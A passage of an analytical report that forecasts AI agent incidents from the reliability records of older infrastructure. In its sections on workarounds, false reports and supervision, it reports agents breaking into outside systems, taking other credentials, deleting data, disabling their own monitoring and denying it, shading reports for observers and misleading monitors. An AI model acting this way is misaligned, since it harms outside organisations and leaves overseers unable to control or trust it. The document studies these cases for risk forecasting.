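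In May 2026, DORA published another report, on the financial return from AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) describes the report's "J-curve", in which productivity dips for one to three months after adoption and then rises. According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after adoption in the report's model. This figure comes from a financial model, so it should not count as a new measurement of how often changes fail.

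The same article gives two more alarming figures, a 242% rise in incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. They can't both come from simple totals for the same teams over the same period. That would mean the number of pull requests fell by about 53%, yet the article reports that teams completed more work. The figures may be medians or come from different groups of teams. Either way, multiplying them to forecast incidents would be a mistake.

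When a company makes many more changes, its failures can rise sharply even if its failure rate rises only slightly. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the growth in changes led Spotify to review its reliability controls. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and 50 of them (5%) fail. If it doubles its changes and the failure rate rises to 6%, it will have 120 failures. It would have had 100 even at the old rate, so most of the increase comes from volume. To keep failures at 50 a month, the company would have to halve its failure rate to 2.5%.

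Data from companies that sell tools to software teams also give a mixed picture of 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from the newsletter of the automated testing company CircleCI, reported on more than 22 million automated workflows from August. The success rate on main branches, the shared code that teams release from, had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing broken main branches sooner. This is some evidence that teams had begun to adapt.

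By contrast, Plandek's *2026 Engineering Productivity Benchmarks* (2026) found that teams that worked with autonomous or semi-autonomous agents for six months delivered 27% fewer stories (units of planned work) per reported bug, which means about 37% more bugs per story. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which uses records from 22,000 developers, also found that signs of quality and stability had worsened since its 2025 data. The median time a pull request spent in review had risen by 441%.

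These results could all be correct. CircleCI measures whether code passes its tests, and Plandek counts the bugs people find in the work. If agents get better at writing code that passes tests but still misunderstand what users need, the pass rate and the bug count will both rise. None of the three companies is a neutral observer, and none of these figures isolates incidents that an agent caused.

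### Outages of the model services

An agent can also fail because the model it depends on is unavailable. A forecaster should count these outages separately from the agent's own mistakes. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 high-severity incidents in model services into four types: failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. All four are failures of the service, and most would have been familiar to a cloud engineer ten years earlier.

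Agents are particularly vulnerable to brief service errors because one task may require many requests to the model. If each request succeeds 99.9% of the time, a task with 200 requests has only an 82% chance of finishing without an error. If errors are brief and independent, allowing one retry per request raises the chance of finishing the task to 99.98%. During an outage, retries fail too, and an agent interrupted partway through a change may leave a system in an unintended state.

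Availability figures don't show how many agents were in the middle of a task when a service failed or what happened to their work. OpenAI's four-hour outage in December 2024, for example, would on its own leave availability at about 99.95% for the year.

Counting outages together with agents' mistakes can reverse the apparent trend in failure rates. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 runs in a year and 200 fail, 150 of them because the model service was down. The next year they make the same number of runs and 100 fail, with no outages. The overall failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, but the agents' own error rate rises from 0.5% to 1%.

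## Which agent failures repeat older ones and which differ in kind

Once a forecaster counts model outages separately, the remaining failures are the agents' own mistakes. Older incident records can help predict those mistakes only if engineers, scripts and control planes made similar ones.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for continuity in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without a technical breakthrough. They would use existing methods from other fields, including monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege", the rule that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. They still consider AI important. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) notes that they compare it to electricity, and quotes their complaint that both utopians and dystopians treat AI as "akin to a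 separate species".

On this view, an agent that deletes a live database has exposed a missing safeguard that a script or a tired engineer would eventually have exposed, and the company should add it. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, by McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, extends the argument to more dramatic cases from 2026, in which agents broke out of tests and into other companies' systems. It treats these as containment failures and argues that 30-year-old security practices still decide the outcome.

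The opposing argument is that an agent chooses its own means. A programmer decides in advance which commands a script can run, so testers can work through them. An agent puts together a new sequence of commands each time, and may try another if a restriction blocks the first. Its past successes therefore show only that the sequences it chose worked.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects the idea that AI is merely a new tool. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technology. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes a more practical case for treating agents separately, recommending that investigators examine an agent's tools, its written reasoning and how its developer trained it. Logs and release notes provide rough equivalents in ordinary post-mortems, but a storage server has no equivalent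 of training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks.

### Failures with a close counterpart

Deleting the wrong thing is an old mistake, and Spotify, the UK Ministry of Justice and one of Railway's customers all made it without an AI agent. Amazon relied on this similarity when it defended Kiro by saying that a person with the same role could have done the same. The PocketOS agent differed in how it got its access. When its own credential did not match, it looked for another one, whereas a deletion script that can't log in stops.

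An old kind of failure can also return in a new model. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, summarizes complaints from several developers in July 2026, a year after the Replit deletion.

Agents may also behave differently when they repeat a task, much like software with timing bugs. In the 1985 Tandem study, Gray looked at 132 software faults in a program that managed printing. In 131 of them, a second copy of the program took over and completed the same operation. If an agent makes a destructive choice or a timing bug appears in one run out of 200, a test of 20 runs has a 90% chance of missing it.

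Agent failures differ from Tandem's in recovery and repair. Tandem's program stopped when it detected a fault, so trying again was safe. An agent that picks a harmful command usually carries it out without any error message, and its next attempt starts from a damaged system. Engineers can remove a timing bug once they understand it, whereas language models normally generate text partly at random, so some variation remains after any repair.

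Agents that share a model resemble the servers that shared VMware's faulty hypervisor in 2008. The resemblance is close when the model service goes down, because every agent that depends on it stops. It is weaker for agents' mistakes, because the VMware hosts all failed on the same date, while a weakness in a shared model would produce scattered incidents. Agents have different tasks and may respond differently even to the same task.

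A common cause is harder to notice when the incidents are scattered across many companies. Suppose 1,000 companies each make 2,000 agent runs a month, and a new model raises the rate of destructive mistakes from one in 100,000 runs to one in 20,000. The monthly total rises from 20 incidents to 100, yet about 90% of the companies have none in a given month. Only someone who collected reports from all of them would see the fivefold increase.

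Hostile instructions, the most common cause in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, also have a precedent. Attackers used to type database commands into website forms, and poorly written programs ran them. Developers largely solved this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treated the text as a command. But a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and nobody has yet found an equally reliable way to keep them apart. Past rates of either kind of attack are a weak basis for forecasts because attackers change their methods when old ones stop working.

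### Working around restrictions

Some agents that meet a restriction look for another way to finish their task. Older infrastructure has a much weaker version of this behavior. The storage servers in Amazon's 2011 outage kept searching for free space after there was none, and a Kubernetes controller keeps replacing containers that stop, but both only repeat steps that an engineer wrote.

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health insurance program Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later told the agency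 that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted data.

The breach caused no outage that anyone could have noticed. OpenAI had recorded it by August 12, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs, and emailed Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later. A forecaster who counts incidents by disclosure date would place this one in September instead of June.

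In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises, and it disclosed a fourth in September. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

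Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, withdrew that explanation. Anthropic had edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and rerun the model from points within the incident. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence one piece at a time were much more likely to recognize a real system.

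Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and did not consider this a new kind of misalignment. It needed about six weeks and complete transcripts to move from its earlier explanation to this one. Researchers who classify incidents from news reports have much less evidence.

Another model, which Anthropic used only internally, stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so a catalogue that recorded only the original incident would make the model look safer than it was.

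Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyberattack. But the OpenAI agent in Australia was doing research, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases outside hacking exercises. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

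Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic also cut off web access in all its internal tests. The "4" in the headline is the number of categories in Anthropic's report, each of which may contain several cases, so it can't be used as an incident count.

Other collections can't provide a rate either. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarizes them as models hiding mistakes and breaking rules. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. METR includes only cases in which the agent clearly acted against its user's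 intention, so the proportion doesn't apply to agent failures in general.

Anthropic's incidents can be compared with two measures of exposure. The July review found three incidents in 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. The later review found four in about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, or one in 120 million. The rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500 because most of the added transcripts had little to do with hacking exercises. Neither is a good base rate for a company's agents. All the incidents came from exercises built by one outside partner, so the most relevant exposure would be the number of runs with both an open connection and a task likely to lead the model to use it.

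The closest human counterpart to an agent's workaround is breaking a rule to get a job done. But an employee who considers breaking into a government website to finish a report knows they could be fired or prosecuted, and written rules work partly because people know this. The agents at Replit and PocketOS also had written rules but broke them.

An agent can also keep trying after a check blocks it. A check that stops 90% of harmful attempts works well against a mistake that someone makes once, but over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%. Security engineers already plan for attackers who keep trying, but they have rarely had to plan for the same behavior from a program they installed themselves.

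Narayanan and Kapoor's side can reasonably reply that permissions and backups limit damage, such as a deleted database, whether a person, a script or an agent caused it. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as planned.

An agent is harder to isolate when its task requires outside access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions online. Backups can't undo a leak. They also belong to the company that runs the agent, while the harm may fall on an outsider such as Services Australia, which had no say in the permissions OpenAI's agent received.

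### False reports

Computer systems gave engineers false reassurance long before agents did. Amazon couldn't update parts of its status page during the 2017 storage outage, and most of the errors injected into Kubernetes produced no error message for the user. Engineers learned to check a system from the outside. They can do the same with an agent by checking the database directly instead of asking the agent whether the data is intact.

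An agent's report can also depend on who will read it. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that outside observers would not see the answers. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to, whereas nobody programmed Mythos 5 to answer this way.

Agents can also interfere with monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes agents that weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one of the agents later denied it. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that these were routine coding tasks and that the reason for the behavior is still unknown.

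An agent's mistaken reasoning can mislead even an intact monitor. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, itself a language model, on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

However, hiding the reasoning from the monitor isn't a general solution. In the internal model's incident, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions.

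This weakens the usual argument for adding a second check. Two monitors that each miss 5% of harmful actions will together miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, but they may still miss nearly 5% if the same misleading explanation causes both to fail on the same actions. The three control-plane machines in the Kubernetes experiments had a similar weakness because they all stored the same wrong value.

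### New models and old repairs

Reliability growth assumes that engineers keep repairing the same system, an assumption that fails when AI models are replaced frequently. Some repairs still work after a model is replaced. For example, a company that has separated its test and live databases keeps that protection with any model. Instructions tuned to an older model may not work with a new one.

The power law gives an idea of the cost. With λ = 10 and β = 0.5, a system has 100 incidents in its first 100,000 runs. Suppose instead that a new model arrives after every 25,000 runs and the failure rate starts again from the beginning. Each of the four models then has 50 incidents, for a total of 200. In general, if k models share the same total use equally, the number of incidents grows by a factor of

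k^(1−β).

The λ of each of the three later models would have to be one third of the first model's to bring the total back to 100. If half of the failures instead come from tools and permissions, where repairs carry over, the total is 150.

Complete resets are probably too pessimistic, since developers test new models and learn from old ones. But improvement is uneven. After its incidents, Anthropic tested eight models in two kinds of simulation. One was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The other consisted of coding tasks that tempted the model to leave its sandbox. The table follows Anthropic's order, which runs roughly from older to newer models:

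| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action (hacking exercise) | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox (coding tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The sixth model had the lowest rate of harmful actions of all, although a curve fitted to the first five results would have suggested that it would be very dangerous. Opus 5 tried to leave the sandbox about three quarters less often than Opus 4.6. It took severely harmful actions more often in the hacking exercise, though chance could explain much of that increase. Anthropic's figures show a higher rate of attempts to leave the sandbox for Sonnet 4.6 than for Mythos 5, although its commentary names Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try.

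These percentages are much too high to use as rates for everyday work. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and the models took severely harmful actions only after correctly concluding that something about the situation was fake. The differences between models are more informative than the percentages themselves, although Anthropic doubts that the tests rank the models precisely.

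Minor lapses don't reliably predict serious ones either. Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 both reasoned their way around a constraint in about 2.5% of episodes late in training. Yet in tests designed to provoke severe forms of the same reasoning, Opus 4.6 was among the worst models and Mythos 5.1 was the best. A company that counted its agents' small rule violations after a model upgrade might learn little about the risk of a serious one.

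Reliability growth also depends on finding the fault. CrowdStrike traced its 2024 failure to a single missing value. Anthropic had full transcripts and could rerun the model, but it found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning. It suspects that flawed training tasks, which rewarded cheating, caused much of the difference between models in attempts to leave the sandbox. Facebook's engineers could not explain many of their network incidents either, so unexplained failures are not new. But Anthropic can measure an improvement without knowing which fault it has removed, or whether that fault might return.

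Customers may not notice that something has changed. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that employees without engineering training had built in an aerospace company's legal department. When someone asked how the company would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, nobody knew. Such an agent can get worse after a model update, an expired permission or a change in an outside service, even if its owner never changes it.

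Reddit's 2023 outage, in which an upgrade renamed a label that the network depended on, partly resembles an agent failure caused by a model change. Engineers could have looked for the renamed label in the release notes or searched their configuration for the old name, but release notes can't list every situation in which a new model will act differently. Levy and Berger propose scheduled checks of each agent's data sources, tools, permissions and typical answers. Their prototype gave the expected result in all six scenarios, but they wrote the scenarios themselves and did not measure how many real failures it would catch.

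Replacing a model also has an advantage. The vendor can correct a fault for all its users at once, faster than any company could retrain all its engineers. Mythos 5.1 had far lower rates than Mythos 5 in both simulations, and its users did not have to discover the problem for themselves. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, so it can carry some lessons from one model to the next. Facebook's network improved similarly when the company replaced its old switches with a better design.

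The same process can deliver a worse model to everyone. On Anthropic's ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the average score rose from about 2.4 for Mythos Preview to 4 for Mythos 5, then fell to 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. A staged release would catch a change in a common failure but not in a rare one. If a trial group makes 100,000 runs and the rate of destructive mistakes doubles from one in 100,000 to one in 50,000, the vendor should expect two incidents instead of one, a difference it could not distinguish from chance.

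### Supervision

Companies often respond to these problems by having a person supervise the agent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the parts they could not automate. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes, and their skills fade when they stop doing the work.

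As an agent becomes more reliable, its reviewer can catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one task out of 20 and an alert reviewer catches 95% of these mistakes, so one task in 400 does damage. A later model makes such a mistake in one task out of 1,000, but the reviewer, who now rarely sees one, catches only half, so one task in 2,000 does damage. Harmful mistakes have become 50 times less frequent, but damage has become only five times less frequent.

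Bainbridge also saw that it is hard to check a computer that decides faster than people or weighs more information. The operator can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Grigorev was in this position when Claude Code proposed its final command, which sounded logical. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, too long for any reviewer to follow every step.

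Bainbridge asked who would notice if an automatic alarm stopped working. Levy and Berger acknowledge the same problem with their auditor, which, like the agents it checks, is built on a language model and could degrade after an update.

These problems also occur without agents. Because their systems usually worked, Amazon in 2017 and Reddit in 2023 had hardly practiced the recoveries they had to carry out. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person, may require the most spending on training. Spotify's recovery drills are an example of such training. A company that lets agents handle its routine repairs will have to schedule similar drills, because its engineers will no longer get the practice from their daily work.

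## What the base rates predict for agents, and where they stop

Nobody knows how many incidents AI agents caused this year, so a forecaster can't predict next year's total with any confidence. It is easier to predict a ratio, the number of incidents over the next 12 months divided by the number over the last 12. The unknown starting number cancels out, provided the definition of an incident stays the same. This forecast counts only incidents in which an agent damages data or interrupts a service with no attacker involved. The ratio is the product of two others:

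growth in incidents = growth in use × change in failure rate

The records of older infrastructure can suggest the change in failure rate. The growth in use has to come from data about agents.

### How fast use is growing

The best measure of use would be the number of agent runs, but AI companies don't publish it, so the nearest substitute is capacity. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, for the research group Epoch AI, November 2026) uses chip sales and an index of chip performance to estimate how much agent work the world's AI chips could handle. This capacity grew 4.6 times, while the chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6 times, so each unit of computing power could handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

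Capacity only approximates how much agents are used, because chips can sit idle or serve chatbots instead. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while use of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) was growing about tenfold, both at Google and in an estimate for all providers. Use can outgrow capacity for a while if some chips were idle or if customers move to smaller models. Token growth may also overstate growth in agent runs. If token use grows tenfold and the average run uses twice as many tokens, the number of runs grows fivefold.

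Some groups of users are far from the average. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about every month. At that pace, spending would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so the pace can hardly last. Growth in total capacity may also slow, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by only about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

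### Two scenarios for the next year

One possible reference class is mature infrastructure. In Uptime Institute's surveys, the rate of data center outages fell by about 12% a year. If agents improve at that pace while their use grows 4.6 times, incidents grow by

4.6 × 0.88 = 4.05,

or about fourfold.

The other is a young system whose engineers keep fixing faults, which the power law describes. If β is 0.5 and cumulative use grows 4.6 times, the failure rate falls to 4.6^(−0.5), or 47% of its earlier level. Incidents then grow by

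4.6 × 0.47 = 2.1.

Halving the failure rate would therefore still leave twice as many incidents. To keep the number constant, agents would have to cut their failure rate by 78% in one year.

Other assumptions about use and improvement give these increases in incidents:

| Growth in use | Rate falls 12% | Power law, β = 0.7 | Power law, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
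| 3.4 times | 3.0 times | 2.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.6 times | 4.0 times | 2.9 times | 2.1 times |
| 10 times | 8.8 times | 5.0 times | 3.2 times |

With a 12% fall, the result depends almost entirely on how much use grows. The 12% is an observed trend, but it comes from an old industry with few easy fixes left, and it measures outages per data center rather than per unit of work. Agents are a young technology and should be able to improve faster, so fourfold growth is a fairly pessimistic forecast. It is not the worst case, because failure rates can also rise.

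The power-law result depends on β, which nobody has measured for agents, and on how much people had already used agents. The calculation assumes that cumulative use grows as fast as yearly use, which is true after several years of steady growth. If agents had existed for only one year, 4.6 times as much use in the second year would bring cumulative use to 5.6 times its first-year level, and incidents would increase by only 37%.

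Replacing the underlying model doesn't necessarily change the ratio of second-year to first-year incidents. If developers replace it once a year and the failure rate returns to its initial level each time, both years have more incidents than they would without the reset, but the second still has 2.1 times as many as the first. If they replace it once in the first year and twice in the second, the ratio rises to about 3.

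One rough check comes from the coding-agent sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, in which developers' corrections per message probably fell by more than half in 15 months. A fall of exactly half would be 43% a year, which would give 2.6 times as many incidents. But part of the decline may have come from a change in the mix of sessions, and most of the corrections concerned wasted effort rather than damage.

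For a single company, chance matters as much as the choice of scenario. Tang and colleagues' data contained about one hard-to-reverse failure per 1,870 sessions. At that rate, a company with 5,000 sessions last year would have averaged 2.7 such failures. If its use grows 4.6 times, it should expect about 11 next year if the failure rate falls 12%, or about six if the rate follows the power law. The actual number would usually be between 5 and 18 in the first case and between 2 and 11 in the second, so a company that had eight could not tell which scenario it was in.

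Forecasts further ahead depend even more on how much agents are used. Li and Bye (2026) calculated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the computing power produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. If 100 million agents each made ten runs a day and one run in a million destroyed data, there would be 1,000 destructive incidents a day. That failure rate is far too low for most companies to detect in testing.

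### What the older record supports

The causes of agent incidents are the easiest part to forecast. Deleting a live system instead of a test system, granting more access than a task needs, and applying a bad change everywhere at once have recurred in every period since 2005, and the first two have already appeared among agents. A forecaster can be confident that they will cause incidents next year too.

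Agent incidents are also likely to increase during rapid growth. Facebook had 9.4 times as many network incidents in 2017 as in 2011, mostly because its network had grown. Every entry in the table above exceeds one for the same reason.

Companies will probably keep adding safeguards after losses, as Amazon did when it limited its server-removal tool after the 2017 S3 outage and Railway did when it delayed deletions in 2026. But the older record suggests these repairs will be patchy. Eight years after the S3 outage, Amazon's load balancers still had no comparable limit.

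It is much harder to forecast when agent failure rates will level off. The power law has no plateau, so an estimate needs other data. Jones's ten improving systems ended with failure rates averaging 17% of their initial ones. If agents level off at 17% of today's rate, with β between 0.4 and 0.7 and use growing between 2.5 and 4.6 times a year, they will reach that level in two to six and a half years. This range is too narrow because the 17% averages very different systems. A design change can also alter the whole path, as it did in Facebook's network after 2015.

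Past infrastructure transitions provide no base rate for some harms. In Australia, OpenAI's agent failed to get data from one organization and then broke into another to look for it. No storage server or deployment script has ever done this. The rate of break-ins by people is a poor substitute, because people who break into government systems usually intend to from the start. Records of agents' actions are the only direct evidence about this behavior.

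### Technologies that companies abandoned

The four transitions all became routine, which is why their records are available. Studying only successful transitions makes improvement look more certain than it was. Suppose ten technologies start with the same failure rate. Four cut it by 80% and become routine, while the other six never improve and companies abandon them. A forecaster who studies only those four will expect an 80% fall, but the average across all ten is 32%.

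The bias affects the number of incidents less than it affects the failure rate, because an abandoned technology soon stops causing incidents. In effect, the four transitions show how failure rates behave if agents become routine. Growing use makes that likely for agents in general, but companies could still abandon particular uses, such as letting agents change live databases.

Four of the 14 systems in Jones's data showed no improvement, which allows a crude correction to the forecast. If agents have a 4-in-14 chance of a constant failure rate and otherwise follow the power law with a β of 0.5, the average forecast rises from 2.1 to 2.9 times as many incidents. This correction is probably too small, because the failure rates of those four systems rose and the military handbooks that supplied most of the data may have left out abandoned projects.

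Widespread adoption doesn't prove that a technology became more reliable. Facebook probably had about 20% more incidents per network device in 2017 than in 2011, and the company grew anyway. Customers may accept a constant failure rate if the technology is useful enough.

### What a clean record proves

A company that has had no agent incidents may conclude that its agents are safe. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n runs without a failure is

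(1 − p)^n.

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, the highest failure rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is the rate that would give a 5% chance of no failures. For large n, this is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 runs with no failure, the true rate could still be 0.3%. At 10,000 runs a month, that would mean about 30 failures a month.

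Showing that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, it takes about 474,000 runs in total.

These figures assume that the test runs resemble later use and are independent of each other. A thousand runs made up of ten tasks repeated a hundred times each may provide little more evidence than ten different tasks, and ten successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. Changing the model also weakens the evidence. If a company makes 5,000 runs between model updates and restarts its count after each update, it can never show that its failure rate is below 0.06%, even after years without an incident.

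Detecting an improvement also takes many failures. If a company compares two periods with equal use and the true failure rate has halved, it needs about 45 incidents in the first period and 23 in the second to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At a starting rate of one incident per 2,000 runs, that means 90,000 runs in each period. Most companies will never have that many serious incidents, so only AI vendors, hosting providers, or researchers who combine many companies' records could reliably measure the trend.

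### Why repair times mislead

Repair times may not get around this shortage, even though every incident has one. In 2021, Davidovič tested whether a company could detect an improvement in its average repair time. According to *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022), Davidovič repeatedly split real incidents into two groups, shortened the repair times in one group and compared the averages. If the average were a good measure, it would nearly always have been lower for the shortened group.

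Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results for three companies, and Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, gives the number of incidents in each company's data:

| Company | Incidents in the data | Simulations in which repair times seemed to get longer | Simulations that showed a gain of at least 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 798 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 350 | 40% | 50% |
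| C | 2,186 | 20% | 64% |

Although every incident in one group had been shortened, that group still had the longer average in about four simulations out of ten at two of the companies. This happened least often at the company with the most incidents, in one simulation out of five.

Nash repeated the experiment with the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public incident reports Nash started at the software company Verica. With about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, the average again moved the wrong way about a third of the time. In a later version, which Nash describes in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, every incident in one group was 10% shorter. Only a company with thousands of incidents came close to showing the true change, and even its results were sometimes wrong.

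This happens because most incidents are short but a few last very long, so whichever group happens to contain those few has the higher average. One incident in the VOID lasted 116 hours because a company was updating some logs and wasn't very concerned about it.

Verica concluded that companies should stop using the average to measure reliability. That is right for small changes, but the average can still reveal a large one. In a comparison of two groups of 100 incidents, where the standard deviation is three times the average, the measured average would rise about 40% of the time even if the true average fell by 10%, much as in the simulations. If the true average fell by 50%, that would happen only about 7% of the time. A forecaster can therefore give some weight to Talluri and colleagues' finding that the longest cloud failures shortened by a factor of four to ten. The few published recovery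 times for agent incidents can't show any trend.

Duration is also a poor measure of harm. Nash found no correlation between duration and severity across the roughly 7,000 incidents, apart from tiny effects at two companies. The companies assign their own severity labels, which may hide a weak relationship.

The VOID is another example of why raw incident counts are a poor measure of reliability. It held 1,856 reports from 610 organizations in March 2022 and almost 10,000 from 613 organizations later that year. The fivefold increase came from collecting more reports, not from a sudden drop in software reliability.

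### The largest losses

Long outages affect customers more than their number suggests. Brooker (2026) explains this with the inspection paradox: a customer is more likely to run into a long outage than a short one, simply because it lasts longer. If X is the length of an outage and E denotes an average, a customer who arrives at a random moment during an outage waits on average

E[X²] / (2E[X])

for the service to return. Suppose a service has nine outages of ten minutes and one of ten hours. The average outage lasts 69 minutes, but the average customer who encounters one waits another 4.4 hours. The single long outage accounts for 87% of the downtime.

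Financial losses can be even more uneven because their distribution can have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose every incident costs at least $10,000 and the chance of exceeding a given amount halves each time that amount doubles, so half of incidents cost over $20,000 and 1% over $1 million. Among 100 incidents, the largest loss is as likely to be above $1.4 million as below it. Among 400 incidents, that midpoint rises to $5.8 million.

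If losses instead followed a thin-tailed distribution, such as an exponential with a mean of $10,000, the same increase in incidents would raise the median largest loss only from about $50,000 to $64,000. Fourfold growth in agent incidents could therefore quadruple the worst loss or raise it by less than 30%, depending on how heavy the tail of the loss distribution is, which nobody has measured.

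The tail is very hard to estimate from a few cases. In a power-law tail, the chance that a loss exceeds x times the minimum is

x^(−α).

Tang and colleagues found 11 hard-to-reverse episodes. With that many losses, an estimate of α = 1 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.6. The share of losses exceeding a thousand times the minimum would be one in 16 at α = 0.4 and about one in 63,000 at α = 1.6.

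The record of past infrastructure transitions can't settle how bad the worst agent incident could be, because the size of the worst outages has not tracked how often outages occur. The outage rate in Uptime Institute's surveys roughly halved, but its estimate of very damaging outages stayed at 10 to 20 a year worldwide. The CrowdStrike failure also came long after staged rollout had become standard practice at Google and Facebook. A forecaster should give a wide range for the severity of the worst agent incident and not narrow it just because ordinary incidents are becoming rarer.

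### Published forecasts

Several companies have published forecasts about agents and security, though most are hard to compare with the older rates. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicts that 25% of companies' generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. It also expects 15% to have at least one major incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025. The announcement does not explain how Gartner made these forecasts.

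The share of applications with five or more incidents a year can nearly triple when the average number of incidents rises modestly. If incidents occur at random and all applications have the same failure rate, the share rises from 9% to 25% when the average rises from about 2.4 to about 3.4 incidents a year. Under those assumptions, Gartner's forecast for minor incidents amounts to a 43% increase per application over three years.

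The forecast for major incidents is worse. By the same reasoning, the average rises from 0.03 to 0.16 per application per year, about a 5.3-fold increase in four years, or 52% a year. Reliability could still be improving. If each application does twice as much work every year, its workload grows 16-fold over the four years, and major incidents per unit of work fall by two thirds. Gartner's figures also include attacks, whose frequency depends partly on how many people attempt them.

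The credit-reporting company Experian forecast that AI agents could overtake human error as the leading cause of data breaches, according to Insurance Journal's *Experian* (2026). Because the forecast is only that this "could" happen, no outcome can prove it wrong. Agents could also rise in the ranking of causes without becoming more dangerous, as software did at Tandem in the 1980s.

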